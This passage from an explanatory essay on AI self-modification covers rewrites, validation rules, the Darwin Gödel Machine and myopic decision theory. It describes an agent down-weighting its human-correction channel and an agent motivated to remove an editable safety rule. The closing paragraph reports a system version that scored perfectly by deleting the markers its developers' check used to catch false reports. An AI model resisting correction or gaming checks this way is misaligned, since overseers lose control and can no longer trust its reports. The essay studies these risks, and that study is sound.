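A rewrite can also destroy the ability to learn by removing memory. Suppose the correct rule for the robot is "don't cross above k millimetres", where k could be any whole number. This class of rules is still easy to learn, with a VC dimension of 1. But if the robot moves itself to a machine with ten bits of lasting memory, it can be in only 1,024 different states, too few to distinguish every possible value of k. Wang and colleagues prove that no such machine can learn the class in general, however many examples it sees. A robot that had met only shallow water might see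 no difference after the move, but it would be unable to learn about deep water when it later met it.

### Losing the ability to take correction

For designers, the worst case is an agent that still performs well but no longer responds to their corrections. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper by the same three researchers, describes an agent that learns through two channels, one for task reward and one for human correction. If the agent gradually reduces the weight on the correction channel, it can keep improving at its task while each correction has less effect. This can happen without the agent wanting to resist correction, and a test of its present behaviour would not detect the problem.

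The paper's evidence for this is slight. It compares a learner that stopped training at a set limit with one that trained for more than twice as long. Their accuracy on familiar data was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915. After both received the same small set of corrections, accuracy on other cases of the corrected kind rose by 0.0050 for the first and 0.0044 for the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the stated spread around each figure is more than 0.003, several times larger than the difference. Also, neither learner rewrote itself. The paper cites better evidence for a related effect, in which deep neural networks that train for a long time on one task after another can lose their ability to learn new ones.

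### Testing a rewrite in place of predicting it

If an agent can't reliably predict what a rewrite will do, it can test the rewrite first. The cautious policy in the simulation does this and is an example of what Wang and colleagues call a two-gate rule. To pass the first gate, the new version must beat the old one on held-back data by a margin that allows for error in both measurements. If each measured error rate could be off by 0.03 and the designers want a true improvement of at least 0.02, the measured improvement must be at least 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08. To pass the second gate, the new version must belong to a family of limited capacity, which the designers fix before looking at the data. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error rate by at least 0.02, so an agent that starts at 0.40, in a family where the best possible rate is 0.30, can make at most five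 edits.

The best-known system that improves itself by testing is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025. Unlike the Gödel machine, it does not require a proof that a change will help. It starts with one coding agent, built around a language model that never changes. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its own failures on a benchmark and edits its own code. The system then tests the edited agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

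This design has two protections against lost faculties that an agent lacks if it overwrites its only copy. It requires each new agent to still be able to edit code, which crudely checks the ability that later improvements depend on. It also keeps old agents in an archive, including ones with mediocre scores, so a bad edit spoils only one branch.

A higher score doesn't guarantee that nothing got worse. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* is about when one can adopt such edits safely. Its agent handles tasks that ask it to modify its own prompts, tools and code in the same way as tasks from users. Proposing a rewrite is therefore an ordinary action, much as Fallenstein and Soares would treat it, but a separate validation rule determines whether the rewrite is adopted, using tests on sampled user tasks.

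The rule compares gains on tasks the agent used to fail with changes on tasks it used to get right. Suppose the agent used to fail 40% of its tasks, and the edit moves its expected score on the others up or down by 0.05 on average. In the worst case, all those changes are losses, which lower the overall score by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. The edit is a sure improvement if the gains on failed tasks raise the overall score by more than 0.03. The rule adds a margin for measurement error to keep the chance of adopting a harmful edit below a chosen level. The guaranteed gains add up over a series of edits.

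The validation rule that provides this safety can also reject useful edits. In an experiment on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems, an agent produced 288 candidate edits by three methods. On a separate set of tasks, about a third of them met the target for a useful edit, though with wide margins of error. The rule accepted two. One of the rejected edits later showed a gain of at least 0.056 in repeated trials, but the original 48 test tasks had not provided enough evidence to accept it. Useful edits also become harder to confirm as the agent improves. When its score is within u of perfect, no gain can exceed u, and the paper proves that in the worst case the number of trial runs needed to confirm such a gain grows at least in proportion to 1/u.

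The rule also has a gap, because it measures only scores on user tasks. An edit could pass while making the agent worse at proposing further edits, and the argument for special treatment is strongest for edits of this kind. The same paper constructs a case where a successful first update leaves the agent with no chance of producing another good one.

One could add tests of the agent's ability to improve itself, but these have a limit that Demski and colleagues expect for any agent that learns, which is that no test lasts as long as a permanent rewrite. Pretending to make the change helps only in part. A robot that acts for a week as though it had given up its ability to learn finds out what such a week is like, but it doesn't find out the effect of being unable to go back, which it needed to evaluate.

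### A decision theory that ignores its successors

Some designers have proposed the opposite remedy, an agent that doesn't try to predict its effect on its later self. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger set out one such theory in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021). An LCDT agent starts with the same diagram as a causal decision theorist, showing what its action could influence. It then removes every arrow from its present decision to a decision by another agent, counting its own future self as another agent. It still expects people and its later selves to act, but it assumes they will act as it expected beforehand, whatever it does now. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

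The purpose is to prevent deception. An agent that believes it can't change what a person will decide has no reason to mislead that person or to rewrite itself to act differently later.

An LCDT agent would be useless for many jobs, but LCDT was designed for imitation. Suppose the agent's goal is to write what a certain engineer would write next in a long design for a bridge. The engineer's decision comes before the agent's in the diagram, so LCDT cuts no arrow between the agent and its goal, and the agent can work out the engineer's reasoning in full. It can write the first line of a hundred-step plan without expecting to influence the later steps, because its goal is only to match that line. If its goal were instead a finished bridge, it would see no value in a first step whose only use was to prompt its later self to take the second. However, an agent that imitates the engineer also copies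 the engineer's faults, so if the engineer would have lied at some point in the plan, the agent will too.

LCDT is a poor rule for self-modification. The delivery robot's wet-road program was worth 0.737, against 0.690 for leaving its code alone. An LCDT robot would ignore the better driving, because that depends on its later self's decisions, but it would still count the added risk of a failed start. It would therefore value the program at 0.653 and reject it. It would also ignore harm from its later self's decisions, and would take the shortcut over the rocks as readily as the ignorant rover. Its designers also have to specify which parts of the world are agents. For a system whose code runs on many machines, that is as hard to settle as what counts as self-modification.

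### Caution that expected utility already provides

Defenders of the ordinary-action view can reply that none of this calls for a new rule. Expected utility already gives an agent that knows it may be wrong a reason to test its rewrites, keep old copies and avoid changes it can't undo.

Suppose an agent currently earns 0.6 per step, for a discounted total of 6 with γ = 0.9. A permanent patch would raise the per-step amount to 0.8 if the patch is sound and lower it to 0.2 if it is faulty. The agent can install the patch now, or it can first run the patch on a copy for one step while it continues unchanged, learn whether the patch is sound, and install it only if it is.

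| Option | Value if the patch is 60% likely to be sound | Value if it is 99% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the code alone | 6 | 6 |
| Install at once | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 | 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 2 = 7.94 |
| Test first | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6) = 7.08 | 0.6 + 0.9 × (0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 6) = 7.78 |

At 60%, the agent tests the patch without needing a rule that tells it to. It would even be willing to install the patch untested if it could remove it after one bad step, because that would be worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 6) = 7.04, compared with 5.6 if it couldn't go back. The same reasoning applies to actions other than rewrites, so the robot should be as careful about selling its only set of wheels.

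The reply fails when the agent follows expected utility correctly but is wrong about how reliable it is. The agent skips the test if it thinks the patch is more than about 95% likely to be sound. Suppose it is 99% sure, but only 60% of the patches it feels that sure about are sound. It installs the patch at once, expecting 7.94, but gets 5.6 on average, when testing would have given 7.08.

An agent could allow for this. If it gave a 10% chance to its 99% really being 60%, its overall estimate would fall to about 95%, and it would be close to testing the patch of its own accord. But this second estimate comes from the same agent as the first and may be just as bad. The paper on bounded-rational agents points out that telling an agent the size of its own error may not help, because its reasoning about the error is subject to the same error. The paper leaves open whether such knowledge would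 make an agent more reluctant to rewrite itself. A record of past patches would be better evidence than introspection, as long as the agent can still read the record correctly, but a bad rewrite may stop it from doing so. In this respect a rewrite does differ from selling the wheels, which would strand the robot but leave it able to see its mistake.

The designers, however, can doubt the agent more than it doubts itself. A rule that the agent must always test permanent patches loses 0.16 if its 99% estimate of its own reliability is right, and saves 1.48 if the true figure is 60%. The rule is worth having if the designers think there is more than about a one in ten chance that the true figure is 60%. They also use expected utility to decide this, but with their own estimate of the agent's reliability instead of the agent's.

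The agent will disagree with them because, by its own figures, the rule loses 0.16 each time. If it can edit the rule, it therefore has a reason to remove it. Wang and colleagues' two-gate guarantee accordingly holds only if the agent can't change the gate or if every change to the gate preserves the same cap on capacity. In their position paper, they suggest outside approval, hardware limits or a monitor that the agent can't alter, and acknowledge that each has its limits. A small example of the problem has already occurred with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When its developers set it to stop an agent from falsely reporting tool use, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the developers' check used to detect false reports.
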